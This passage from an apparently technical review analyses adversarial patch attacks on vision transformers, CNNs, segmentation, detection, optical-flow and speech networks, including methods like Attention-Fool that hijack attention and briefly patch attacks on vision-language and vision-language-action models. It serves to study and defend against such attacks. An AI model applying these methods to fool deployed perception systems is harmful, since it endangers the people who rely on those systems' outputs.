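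Lovisotto and colleagues argue that ordinary attacks miss much of this weakness because of the softmax. An attention weight a changes with its own score at a rate of a(1 − a), which is close to zero when a is near 0 or 1. In the early and middle layers of most of the transformers they examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about one-twentieth the size of the gradient through the values. An attack that follows the gradient therefore mostly changes the patch's values and does little to increase the attention weight on the patch.

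Their attack, Attention-Fool, avoids the problem by raising the match scores directly, before the softmax. One version raises the patch's scores with all queries, and another targets the query of the class token, an extra token that gathers information from the image and produces the final prediction. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs under a single 16-pixel-wide patch. The "attention" columns combine the ordinary goal with the class-token version.

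| Network | No patch | Corner, ordinary | Corner, attention | Centre, ordinary | Centre, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – | 31.1% | – |
| ViT-base | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| ViT-base, 384-pixel images | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| DeiT-base | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 11.7% |
| DeiT-base, 384-pixel images | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 45.9% |

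Every transformer did worse than ResNet-50 when the patch was in the corner. ResNet-50 did worse than the 384-pixel DeiT-base when the patch was in the centre, though the patch covers only 0.17% of that model's larger image. The attention goal made a large difference to the 384-pixel ViT-base but hardly any to the 384-pixel DeiT-base, where it weakened the attack in the centre.

ViT-base and DeiT-base have essentially the same architecture but were trained differently. ViT had extra training on a larger dataset, while DeiT's training relied on heavily altered photographs. A patch has the same reach in both networks, yet the strongest corner attack left ViT-base with 0.1% accuracy and DeiT-base with 13.1%. DeiT-base was harder to fool even though its query and key weights had the larger stretching factors, so those factors alone don't predict which network will resist a patch.

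### Why some studies reached the opposite verdict

The ranking changes when the damage is not designed to fool the network. Gu and colleagues applied 15 natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, to randomly chosen squares. With 96 of the 196 squares corrupted, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of photographs and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%. In the examples they show, the transformer assigns less attention to corrupted squares but more to adversarial ones. Attention can therefore help against natural corruption and hurt against adversarial patches, because the weight a square receives depends on its content.

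Attention may not be necessary for the first advantage. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) built convolutional networks that matched or exceeded transformers on images unlike the training data. They cut the input into squares, enlarged the kernels and removed some activation and normalisation layers.

Even with adversarial patches, the result depends on how the attacker makes them. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) found that transformers resisted universal patches better than a convolutional network. Gu and colleagues report that universal patches are too weak to be useful when they cover only one square. Their own 16-pixel patches, when moved to other photographs, fooled DeiT-small only 2.1% of the time.

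Training can also reverse the ranking. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) used an attack that pastes up to four pieces of texture from a prepared collection over at most 10% of the image. Under this attack, the transformer DeiT-small was 47.7% accurate and the CNN ResNet-50 was 19.7% accurate. But DeiT-small had been trained with several strong image alterations, including CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another. When ResNet-50 was trained with CutMix and one of the other alterations, its accuracy under attack rose to 52.4%, with almost no change on clean images. The transformer's original advantage is therefore weak evidence about the effect of attention.

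Differences in training may also explain why two studies disagree about faint patches. Fu and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to 8/255 and found that DeiT-small kept 66.8% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for ResNet-50. When they allowed changes of up to 128/255, DeiT-small fell to 14.5% and ResNet-50 to 24.6%. They concluded that transformers withstand weak changes better but strong changes worse. Gu and colleagues, however, found DeiT-small slightly easier to fool even at the faint setting, where attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time against it and 2.9% against ResNet-50. They had trained both networks with the same method, while Fu and colleagues used the official versions, which had been trained differently from each other.

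Fu and colleagues found another reversal when they varied how many pixels the attacker could change within one square. With about a tenth of the pixels changed, DeiT-small kept 69.0% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 57.0%. With about four-fifths changed, DeiT-small fell to 16.6% and ResNet-50 to 26.5%. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) also reports that transformers seem to compensate for patches smaller than a token. This protection is only partial, since an 8-pixel patch in Lovisotto and colleagues' test still lowered ViT-base's accuracy from 85.0% to 50.1%.

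A patch works best when it lines up with the grid of squares. In Gu and colleagues' tests, placing a 16-pixel patch without regard to the grid lowered its success rate on DeiT-small from 61.5% to 47.9%, still higher than the rate on ResNet-50. A misaligned patch overlaps several squares and controls only part of each token.

A finished patch made for DeiT-tiny still worked 29.2% of the time when it was moved sideways by exactly one square, but only 2.5% of the time when it was moved by a single pixel. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) aims to remove this dependence on position by generating patches for arbitrary positions.

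### Is attention the cause, or reach?

MLP-Mixer, a network without attention, helps separate the two explanations. Like a vision transformer, it cuts the image into squares and lets every square affect every other from the first layer. But it combines the squares using learned weights that stay the same for every image, so a patch can't increase its own weight. Gu and colleagues fooled MLP-Mixer on 31.4% of photographs, close to the 30.6% for ResNet-50 and about half the rate for DeiT-small. Immediate access to the whole image therefore doesn't by itself make a network as vulnerable as a transformer.

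The Swin transformer, which uses local attention windows, provides a second comparison. Gu and colleagues found it about as hard to fool as convolutional networks. They suggest that its windows, which shift between layers, stop a single patch from controlling attention across the image. This comparison changes both the early receptive fields and the use of attention, so it doesn't separate their effects as the MLP-Mixer comparison does. Dutta and Zhang still fooled Swin on nearly every image with patches covering 14% of the area.

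More direct evidence comes from DETR, an object detector that passes a convolutional network's feature map to a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues put a 64-pixel patch, less than 0.64% of the image, near the corner and tried to make the detector miss the objects. To avoid counting purely local damage, they ignored any box with more than half its area under the patch. On the ResNet-101 version, an ordinary attack lowered average precision from 54.4 to 31.8, and adding the attention goal lowered it to 2.1.

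They then trained the patch only to attract attention in the transformer's first layer, ignoring the detector's output. Average precision was again 2.1, which is strong evidence that misdirected attention can cause the failure. The effect was smaller on the version with a ResNet-50, where the attention-only patch lowered average precision from 53.0 to 29.5. Here a distant patch made the detector miss most of the other objects, whereas Brown and colleagues had expected a detector to label the patch and still detect them.

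Receptive fields still help explain where a patch works best on a convolutional network. In Lovisotto and colleagues' test, moving the patch from the corner to the centre lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1%, but made little difference to most transformers. Objects tend to be in the middle of ImageNet photographs, so Gu and colleagues repeated their own test on photographs with the main object in a corner. Patches near the centre still fooled the convolutional network most often. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because central pixels affect more of the network's units, which fits the earlier estimate from ResNet-50's effective receptive field.

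### Potential reach and actual influence

A transformer's attention weights depend on the input, so its effective receptive field can differ from image to image. If an image is divided into 196 squares that all score equally, each square supplies 1/196 of the average that attention computes. An attacker who changes one square's pixels so that it gets half the weight makes its share 98 times as large without changing the network. Gradient maps of clean photographs can't reveal this, because they show how the network responds to small changes around the attention weights those photographs produce.

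Naseer and colleagues call this a dynamic receptive field and regard it as a strength. When they blacked out half the squares at random, DeiT-small still classified about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while ResNet-50 classified only 0.1% correctly. In the transformers' later layers, attention concentrated on the remaining squares. This is probably one reason PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the image, had higher provable accuracy with a vision transformer than with a ResNet.

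It is less clear how much of a transformer's attention a successful patch captures. Gu and colleagues' measurements suggest a more modest effect overall than the attention weight close to one that they argue for. In DeiT-small, a patch covering 0.5% of the image received 2.0% of the total gradient for the true class, compared with 0.4% in ResNet-50. The largest gradient fell inside the patch in 8.3% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.2% for ResNet-50.

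Gradients may understate the patch's role, because they become very small when an attention weight is already near one. A patch may need to control only part of the network. *Understanding and Defending Patched-Based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer* (Liu et al., 2023) reports that patches are active in only a few layers. Lovisotto and colleagues found that targeting attention in the first layer alone, along with the usual goal of causing misclassification, reduced ViT-base's accuracy to 0.0%. The same attack left DeiT-base at 36.3%, so the vulnerable layers differ between networks.

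### Limiting the attention one position can receive

If a patch succeeds by taking a large share of the attention, making the weights more even should weaken it. Gu and colleagues' smoothed attention divides every match score by a constant T, known as the temperature, before the softmax:

aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ/T) / Σₗ exp(zᵢₗ/T)

In the example with 196 positions, a score advantage of 5.3 gives the patch half the weight when T is 1. With T = 2, the same advantage gives it only 6.7%, and the attacker needs an advantage of about 10.5 to regain half.

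Gu and colleagues report that smoothing made the transformer harder to fool at several temperatures and rarely lowered its clean accuracy. It helped Swin very little, as expected if local windows already limit how much attention a patch can capture. The benefit for ordinary transformers supports the attention explanation. But smoothing doesn't cap the patch's weight, so the method offers no guarantee against an attacker who can raise the patch's score far enough to dominate.

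Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) apply a similar principle to universal patches in *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers*. They trace the patches' effect to attention and to tokens in the early layers. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) limits the strongest attention weights in networks that label every pixel.

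Another approach, from *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (Guo et al., 2023), discourages tokens from all attending to the same place by penalising those whose attention weights are too similar. This improved robustness on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of natural corruptions, by 2.4%. Natural and adversarial damage can affect attention in opposite ways, so this gain doesn't show that the method protects against patches.

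A defender can also try to find the patch's tokens and change them. Liu et al. report a method that detects more than 95% of adversarial patches. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, apply random transformations to tokens with unusual statistics, aiming to cover at least half the patch. On ViT-base and DINOv2, a widely used vision encoder, they report accuracy under attack within 2 to 3 percentage points of clean accuracy. Their four attacks included those of Brown and colleagues and Karmon and colleagues, but not Patch-Fool or Attention-Fool. Those two would be a more demanding test, particularly if the attacker also trained the patch to have ordinary statistics.

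### Encoders inside larger models

Many current AI systems use a vision transformer as the first stage of a larger model. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses patches to attack vision-language-action models. In these models, an encoder turns a camera image into tokens, and a language model processes them together with a written instruction and outputs an action. A patch could therefore gain influence twice, first in the encoder and then in the language model, which distributes attention across image and text tokens.

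Two recent attacks on such systems show that steering attention can help an attacker who controls the image, but neither isolates the effect of a small patch. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) targets both the attention and the output vectors of vision encoders, and reports large drops in performance on various tasks that use these encoders. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) optimises an image so that a vision-language model's response draws more on the image tokens and less on the text, which made the attack work better on questions it hadn't been optimised for.

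There is less evidence about patch attacks on vision-language models. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) describes such attacks as uninvestigated, although the infrared patch in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* also lowered BLIP-2's scores. That experiment shows that corrupting an encoder's output can worsen a language model's answers, but it doesn't show whether the patch worked by capturing attention or by producing misleading features. Repeating it with a limit on the patch's attention weight would help distinguish these explanations.

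## Do wider receptive fields spread damage when a network labels every pixel?

A segmentation network gives every pixel its own label, such as road, car or sky. This makes it a cleaner test of the receptive-field argument than a classifier, because it scores the classes separately at each position instead of averaging over the whole image. A patch can change a distant label only if it lies in the receptive field of the unit that produces that label, counting every layer up to the output, however strongly it alters the features nearby.

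With some segmentation networks, a patch in one corner of an image can change most of the labels. Others mislabel little beyond the patch itself, which is what Brown and colleagues expected a segmentation network to do.

### Networks with and without attention

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, attacked networks trained on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes labeled with 150 categories. They put a 150-by-150-pixel patch in the lower right corner of each image and adjusted its content over 400 steps to make the network output a complete map of false labels. They used two kinds of target map. Permute swaps each category in the picture for one that doesn't appear there, so objects keep their outlines but get the wrong labels. Strip replaces the whole map with stripes of categories absent from the picture.

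They scored each attack by the overlap between the network's output and the target map. For each category, the overlap is the area labeled with that category in both maps, divided by the area labeled with it in at least one. Two 100-pixel regions that share 50 pixels have an overlap of 50/150, or 33%. The score is the average overlap across categories, and a higher score means a more successful attack.

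In the table, the backbone is the part of the network that extracts features, and the decoder turns them into labels.

| Backbone | Decoder | Attention | Overlap, Permute | Overlap, Strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | UPerNet | none | 5.86% | 4.67% |
| ResNet-101 | FCN | none | 7.01% | 7.05% |
| PoolFormer | FPN | none | 9.57% | 9.47% |
| Swin | UPerNet | local | 20.81% | 16.52% |
| Swin | SeMask | local | 29.25% | 26.11% |
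| ResNet-50 | Nonlocal | global | 40.42% | 38.66% |
| ViT | Segmenter | global | 74.57% | 64.21% |
| DeiT | UPerNet | global | 79.16% | 85.11% |

Yuan and colleagues also mapped the effective receptive fields of three of these networks by applying Luo and colleagues' gradient method to 1,000 images. The field was fairly small for ConvNeXt, wider for Swin with SeMask, and almost as large as the image for ViT. The overlap increased in the same order.

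A separate measurement gives the share of pixels outside the patch that are labeled correctly. Under the Permute attack, this share fell from 80.2% to 9.1% for the ResNet-50 with global attention. For the two Swin networks, it fell from 82–83% to 34.5% and 41.6%. A patch in the corner therefore left most of the rest of the image mislabeled, especially in the network with global attention.

In the networks without attention, the damage may have stayed close to the patch. The patch would cover 8.6% of a 512-by-512-pixel image, for example, so a network that produced the target labels only there would have an overlap of roughly 8.6%. The three networks scored between 5% and 10%.

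### Could something other than attention explain the ranking?

These networks differ in more than their receptive fields, but their decoders can't explain most of the gap. Three of them use the same decoder, UPerNet, and their overlap on Permute still rises from 5.86% with ConvNeXt to 20.81% with Swin and 79.16% with DeiT. Replacing UPerNet with SeMask on a Swin backbone changes the overlap by only about eight points.

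Two comparisons test the role of attention more directly. PoolFormer keeps the general layout of a transformer but replaces attention with simple pooling, and its overlap was 9.57%, close to that of the convolutional networks. The Nonlocal network adds global attention to the features of a convolutional ResNet-50, and its overlap was 40.42%, compared with 7.01% for a deeper ResNet without attention. A transformer's other features are therefore not enough to make a network this vulnerable, and a network can be this vulnerable without them.

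Training is harder to rule out, because the backbones weren't all trained on the same data in the same way. The previous section showed that training alone can reverse a ranking of classifiers. But the gaps here are very large, and they correlate with the type of attention across several designs.

Measuring success by how often a network produces the attacker's chosen labels may also exaggerate the differences, because a network can make many errors without producing those labels. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many correct labels the networks without attention kept. They also tested a 100-pixel patch meant only to cause errors on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Overlap with the true labels fell from 76.1% to 25.5% for the Nonlocal network, which uses global attention, and from 78.9% to 35.6% for Swin with UPerNet. The network with global attention still did worse, but by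 much less than in the targeted attacks.

Some figures also differ between the paper's tables. The Nonlocal network's overlap on Strip is 38.66% in one table and 28.66% in another, and ViT's overlap on Permute is listed as both 74.57% and 70.41%. These discrepancies don't change the order of the three groups.

None of these networks clearly combines a global receptive field with fixed weights, as MLP-Mixer does among classifiers, so the results can't show whether a global receptive field would be harmful without attention.

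### Damage at a measured distance

Nakka and Salzmann (2019) included a network of that kind in an earlier experiment, reported in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*. They added noise of limited strength to static areas of a street scene, such as road and buildings, and tried to make the network label vehicles and other moving objects as the nearest background category. They did not alter the pixels of the objects themselves.

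They then kept the noise at least a given distance from every moving object. The table shows the share of the objects' pixels that received the attacker's label, on images 512 pixels high and 1,024 wide. The attack stopped once it reached 90%, so scores of 90% may understate its strength.

| Network | How it gathers context | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
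| FCN | ordinary convolutions | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | dilated convolutions | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | attention | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | pooling over regions of several sizes | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | learned links between all positions | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

All the networks except DRN have the same ResNet backbone, so they differ mainly in how they combine its features. PSPNet uses pooling instead of attention, yet noise 100 pixels away changed the labels of 60% of the target pixels, more than in DANet. Under a different limit on the noise, the two were almost level, at 23% and 26%. Pooling can therefore spread damage too. Fixed connections to distant regions can be enough for noise there to change a single pixel's label, even though they didn't make MLP-Mixer easier to fool than ResNet-50 as a classifier.

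FCN's result also shows why the effective receptive field matters. If its backbone is at least as deep as ResNet-50, its receptive fields extend more than 240 pixels from their centres. Noise 100 pixels away would then fall well inside them, but it changed none of the labels. The noise's effect dropped sharply between 0 and 50 pixels, a range much closer to the 71-pixel effective radius that Yu and colleagues measured in a ResNet-50 classifier.

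The noise in this experiment covered every static area beyond the minimum distance, so a larger distance also left the attacker fewer pixels to alter. This probably explains part of the decline in each row, but not the differences between networks, which all faced the same restriction.

Nakka and Salzmann also trained a single universal patch, placed at the centre of the image, on 100 images and tested it on 400 others. A patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of all labels in PSANet, 11% in PSPNet, 10% in DANet and 4% in FCN. At 9% of the image, it changed 90%, 83%, 42% and 18%, respectively. The patch was again noise of limited strength added to the image, so one with unrestricted content might change more labels.

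They conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to these attacks, because the context that improves accuracy also spreads the disturbance. Their own figures suggest that context matters more than accuracy, since DRN was slightly less accurate than FCN on clean images (an overlap of 0.64 compared with 0.66) but was still easier to attack from a distance.

### Object detectors misled by the background

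When a detector uses context, a patch can also make it miss objects that the patch doesn't touch. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) attacked YOLOv2, which detects all the objects in an image in one pass. They placed a 100-pixel patch in the top left corner of 416-pixel images and used only images in which it didn't overlap any object of the target class. They also ignored false detections at the patch, so the attack could succeed only by affecting objects elsewhere.

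Universal patches, one trained for each of 20 classes, cut average precision from 76.85 to 56.24 on images not used to train them. In a version with a separate patch for each image, plain white patches and random noise had almost no effect, so merely covering the corner doesn't explain the loss. The damage varied greatly by class. Precision fell from 79.3 to 29.7 for aeroplanes but barely changed for dining tables.

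To narrow the receptive field, they replaced the filters in YOLOv2's later layers with 1-by-1 filters, much as Brendel and Bethge did to build BagNet. The corner patch then had no effect: average precision was 59.55 before the attack and 59.57 after it. But the modified network was 17 points less accurate than the original on clean images, and only about three points better under attack.

Lower accuracy alone doesn't seem to give this protection. A detector that Saha and colleagues trained on adversarial patches scored 64.01 on clean images, not much higher than the detector with the narrower receptive field, but fell to 41.55 under attack. The narrower field is therefore the most likely explanation for the immunity, although replacing the filters also reduces what the network can compute.

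Their preferred defence leaves the architecture unchanged and trains the detector to rely less on distant regions. During training, they calculate how strongly each position in an intermediate feature map affects a detected object's score. They scale these influences to add up to 1 and train the network to concentrate them inside the object's box. The receptive field still covers the whole image, but the effective field should shrink to fit each object.

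With this training, average precision was 76.09 on clean images and 64.84 under attack. The patch lowered precision by 11 points instead of 21, and the training barely reduced accuracy on clean images. The remaining damage shows that the penalty reduces distant influence but doesn't remove it, unlike a hard limit on the receptive field.

### Limiting attention without narrowing the field

Yuan and colleagues take a similar approach to segmentation with their robust attention mechanism, which keeps global attention but limits the weight of any one position. Before the softmax, it replaces each match score z with

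z′ = ½ · (z/(1 + |z|) + 1) · ln((N − 1)T/(1 − T))

where N is the number of positions and T is the largest weight allowed. The fraction z/(1 + |z|) always lies between −1 and 1, so z′ lies between 0 and the logarithm on the right. In the most extreme case, one position has the highest possible score and all the others have 0. Its weight after the softmax is then exactly T.

They chose T = 0.3. For the 196 positions in the previous section's example, this limits the score advantage to ln(195 × 0.3/0.7), or about 4.4, whereas Gu and colleagues' smoothing sets no such limit. The mechanism also drops each attention weight with a probability of one half, even when the network is in use, so some positions give the patch no weight by chance.

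For SegFormer, a segmentation transformer, the cap reduced the overlap on Permute from 49.3% to 34.1%. Random dropping alone reduced it only to 46.8%, and the two together reduced it to 33.7%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The table compares the full mechanism with Gu and colleagues' smoothing on three other networks.

| Network | No defence | Smoothed attention | Robust attention mechanism |
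|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with Nonlocal attention | 40.4% | 32.0% | 14.6% |
| DeiT with UPerNet | 79.2% | 75.1% | 51.7% |
| Swin with UPerNet | 22.8% | 18.0% | 14.3% |

Every position in the first two networks can still affect every other, so their receptive fields are no narrower. The attacks are weaker because each position has less influence over the rest. This supports Yuan and colleagues' view that attention spreads much of the damage.

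The cap applies to each position separately, so it is weaker against a patch that covers several. If a patch fills a 3-by-3 block of the 196 positions and raises all nine to the highest score while the rest stay at 0, the nine together receive about 80% of the attention, even though none exceeds 30%. This may help explain why the attack on the defended DeiT still reached an overlap of 51.7%.

AutoAttack, the strongest of the ten attacks they tried on that network, raised the overlap to 60.4%. They also designed two attacks to exploit the attention weights, but these reached 37.1% and 39.1%, less than the standard method. An attack designed against the defence should do at least as well as a standard one, so these two are weak tests of it.

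### Why noise over the whole image can favour a wide field

Using attacks that could change every pixel of an image, Mao and colleagues had earlier found that Swin's local attention made classifiers less robust than global attention did. This is the opposite of the ranking in segmentation, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to both the attack and the task.

A classifier may need only a few distinctive details to recognise an object. If noise disrupts those details, a unit with a wide receptive field can use evidence from elsewhere in the image. A local patch leaves most of the evidence intact, so a wide field helps less, and it lets the patch influence how the network processes areas the patch doesn't cover. A segmentation network must label all those areas correctly, whereas a classifier needs only one correct answer.

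The explanation is plausible, and it fits Gu and colleagues' finding that attention makes networks more robust to natural corruption but can make them less robust to adversarial patches. However, the two sets of results differ in both attack and task, so we can't tell from them which difference matters more. Testing the same segmentation networks with image-wide noise, and the same classifiers with patches, would separate the effect of the attack from that of the task.

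### Optical flow and the benefit of a wider view

In optical flow, a wide receptive field can also help against a patch. Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel between two video frames, so a network estimates a direction and distance for every pixel. Researchers measure the network's error as the average distance, in pixels, between the estimated and true end points of the motion.

Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, trained a patch to reverse the direction of the estimated flow and pasted it at the same place in both frames, so its true motion was zero. A patch covering 0.1% of the image raised FlowNetC's error from 14.6 to 29.1 pixels, and one covering 4.8% raised it to 95.3. PWC-Net's error rose only from 11.0 to 12.5 with the larger patch. When they left the area under a universal patch out of the error calculation, FlowNetC's error was still 80.7,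 so nearly all the damage was outside the patch.

"Attacking Optical Flow" attributes FlowNetC's vulnerability to patches to its encoder-decoder design, which compresses the image into a coarse feature map and then expands it again. By the end of the encoder, the patch affected activations across the whole map, and the decoder amplified them. PWC-Net instead starts with a rough estimate of the motion and refines it at successively higher resolutions. This explanation resembles the receptive-field argument, since later units in a deep encoder have wide receptive fields.

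Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, disputed it. They first found that Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the pixel values differently from how they were scaled when FlowNetC and its successor, FlowNet2, were trained. With the correct scaling, a patch covering 2.1% of the image, placed at the worst location, raised FlowNetC's error from 11.5 to 52.7 rather than to 94.5. FlowNet2's error rose only from 10.1 to 12.4, so most of its apparent weakness had come from the scaling error.

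FlowNetS is a direct counterexample to the original explanation. It has the same encoder-decoder design as FlowNetC but lacks the correlation layer, which finds motion by comparing each local feature in one frame with features at nearby positions in the other. Its error rose only from 14.3 to 17.4.

To test the correlation layer, Schrodi and colleagues recorded its output for a patch of random noise, then substituted that output during an attack with the adversarial patch at the same location. This reduced the error from 26.0 to 12.7. Replacing the features that bypass the correlation layer didn't help.

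They argue that the patch works because its pattern repeats. If a unit's receptive field lies entirely inside a striped patch, its feature in one frame matches many positions in the other equally well, and the later layers spread this ambiguity into the surrounding area. FlowNetC's fields are only 31 pixels wide when they reach the correlation layer. In a circular patch 102 pixels across, the field of any unit centred within about 29 pixels of the middle covers only the pattern. A field 103 pixels wide would always include part of the image outside the patch.

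An attacker therefore shouldn't need to train the pattern, and a disc of black and white stripes was almost as harmful as an optimised patch. The table gives the error when this disc covers 2.1% of the image and is placed where it does the most harm.

| Network | Field width before correlation | Error without patch | Error with striped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 31 | 11.5 | 46.1 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 103 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
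| PWC-Net | 631 | 12.6 | 16.9 |
| RAFT | 106 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| RAFT with FlowNetC's encoder | 31 | 6.3 | 19.1 |

Robust FlowNetC is the researchers' modified version of FlowNetC, with more layers before the correlation step and an improved training procedure. They built several variants with receptive fields from 19 to 103 pixels wide, and the worst error generally fell as the field widened. The two variants with 5-by-5 kernels had higher errors than this trend would predict, so width wasn't the only influence.

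They also widened the field by dilating the kernels. This again protected the network but made it less accurate. At the highest dilation, the error was 18.8 without a patch and 23.4 with an optimised patch. A patch of random noise gave 23.3, so almost all the extra error came from covering part of the scene. Because dilation adds no layers, this is good evidence that field width matters separately from depth.

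The RAFT experiment tested the opposite change, giving a robust network FlowNetC's narrower encoder to make it vulnerable. The version in the table also lacks RAFT's separate context encoder, which supplies information about the first frame. Either change alone raised the error under attack only to about 10, so the narrow receptive field was most harmful when the network had no other source of context.

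These experiments favour Schrodi and colleagues' account of where the error begins. They don't contradict the idea that wide fields spread the error, because the researchers varied the field only before the correlation layer, not in the later layers that carry the error across the image. A wide field can therefore help in the earlier layers, by making the patch easier to tell from its surroundings, and still do harm in the later ones by carrying a mistake further.

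Later networks appear to avoid the problem in most cases. *Detection Defenses* (2023) shows example scenes in which RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer correctly estimated zero motion at the patch, while FlowNetC's estimate deteriorated across the entire image. FlowFormer is a transformer, so attention doesn't always spread a patch's damage. The patch is a motionless object in this task, so a network that matches it correctly makes no error there that could spread to the rest of the image.

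## How much of a recording does each unit of a speech model take in?

In a speech model, a unit's receptive field is mainly a stretch of time, rather than an area of the scene as in an image network. *Understanding Adaptive, Multiscale Temporal Integration In Deep Speech Recognition Systems* (Keshishian, Norman-Haignere and Mesgarani) puts the timescale of phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, at tens of milliseconds and that of words at hundreds. Most current speech models can nevertheless combine evidence from the whole recording, though some do so much earlier in the network than others.

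### From waveform to log-mel spectrogram

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings called samples. Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, uses 16,000 samples per second. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes its input as a spectrogram with windows 25 milliseconds (400 samples) long that start every 10 milliseconds (160 samples), an interval called the hop. *Raw Waveform Encoder with Multi-Scale Globally Attentive Locally Recurrent Networks* (2021) argues that fixing these common values in advance loses information.

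For each window, the software does the following:

1. Fade the 400 samples towards zero at both ends, using a bell-shaped curve called a Hann window.
2. Apply a Fourier transform, which gives the strength and phase (the timing of the peaks) of each frequency. Keep the strength and discard the phase.
3. Combine the frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly like human hearing. Whisper originally had 80 bands, and later versions have 128, according to *DiCoW* (2025).
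4. Take the logarithm of each band's value.

Thirty seconds of sound gives 3,000 frames, or 240,000 cells with 80 bands. Whisper pads shorter recordings to 30 seconds.

Before the network's first layer runs, Whisper's software sets a floor 80 decibels below the loudest cell in the spectrogram and raises any quieter cell to that floor, according to Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram*. A very loud added sound can therefore change quiet cells anywhere in the recording. This probably matters only for cells that are close to silent, because 80 decibels is a wide range.

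### How a spectrogram differs from a photograph

Shifting a word along a spectrogram's time axis leaves it the same word, but shifting it up the frequency axis can change the pitch or the vowel. Kernels that slide along the frequency axis can still be useful, because speakers' voices differ in frequency. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), a paper on a Baidu speech recognition system, reports that replacing one time-only convolutional layer with three two-dimensional ones reduced word errors on noisy speech by 23.9%.

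Sounds add together instead of covering one another, so *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) could make noisy training data by adding recordings of noise to clean speech. The waveforms add, but the energies in the spectrogram don't simply add. Two equal waves of the same frequency can cancel out or produce four times the energy of one, depending on their timing.

The logarithm makes the effect more uneven. If we ignore timing, adding 1 unit of energy to a cell that already has 1 unit raises its base-10 logarithm by 0.3, while adding it to a cell with 0.001 units raises the logarithm by 3. An added sound therefore changes pauses much more than loud speech. *Producing adversarial audio*, a write-up of an attack on Whisper, reports this pattern. The attack altered the regions without speech and left the speech regions alone.

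An attacker who controls the waveform also can't set the cells one by one. Adjacent windows share 15 of their 25 milliseconds. The windows before and after a frame together cover every sample in it, so if both are silent, the frame must be silent too. An attacker can come close to changing a single frame by adding a one-sample click at the middle of its window. In each neighbouring frame, the Hann window reduces the click to about 10% of its height, or 1% of its energy. But the click's energy spreads across all of the frame's frequency bands, because such a short sound has no definite pitch.

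*Producing adversarial audio* deals with this constraint by changing the spectrogram directly. Every few steps, it converts the spectrogram back to sound and recomputes it from that sound, so that it always matches a real signal. The attacker also has some freedom, because different waveforms can have the same spectrogram. For example, turning a waveform upside down doesn't change any cell.

Audio classifiers can fail even when an attacker has far less control. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, ICASSP 2026) tested an attack that made each frequency band louder or quieter by a constant factor throughout the recording. The attacker could adjust only 64 numbers for CNN14, a convolutional classifier, and 128 for PaSST, a transformer, yet accuracy fell substantially on three datasets. The researchers chose this restriction to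 imitate different microphones and rooms, whereas the overlap between windows limits every attacker who works with real sound.

### Whisper's first layers

Whisper's encoder, which turns the spectrogram into vectors, starts with two convolutional layers. Both have kernels 3 frames wide, and the second has a stride of 2. By the receptive-field formula, each unit after these layers takes in

r = 1 + (3 − 1) + (3 − 1) · 1 = 5 frames

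The stride of 2 turns 3,000 frames into 1,500 positions, 20 milliseconds apart. Five frames span four 10-millisecond hops and one 25-millisecond window, or 65 milliseconds in total. *Stride-k Subsampling* (Cho, Choi and Kim, 2026), a paper on making Whisper faster, gives the same figures.

The kernels are one-dimensional and cover all the frequency bands, so after the two layers each unit takes in the full height of the spectrogram but only 0.17% of its length.

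Now consider an added sound lasting 0.64 seconds, a length that Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, use in their attacks on Whisper. It has 10,240 samples, which is 64 hops. The window formula gives

⌈(64 + 5 − 1)/2⌉ = 34 positions

or about 2.3% of the 1,500. Including the windows that only partly overlap the sound raises the limit to 36. Even BagNet-9, the image classifier with the narrowest fields in the earlier tests, has a larger share of its positions (3.4%) within reach of a 2% patch.

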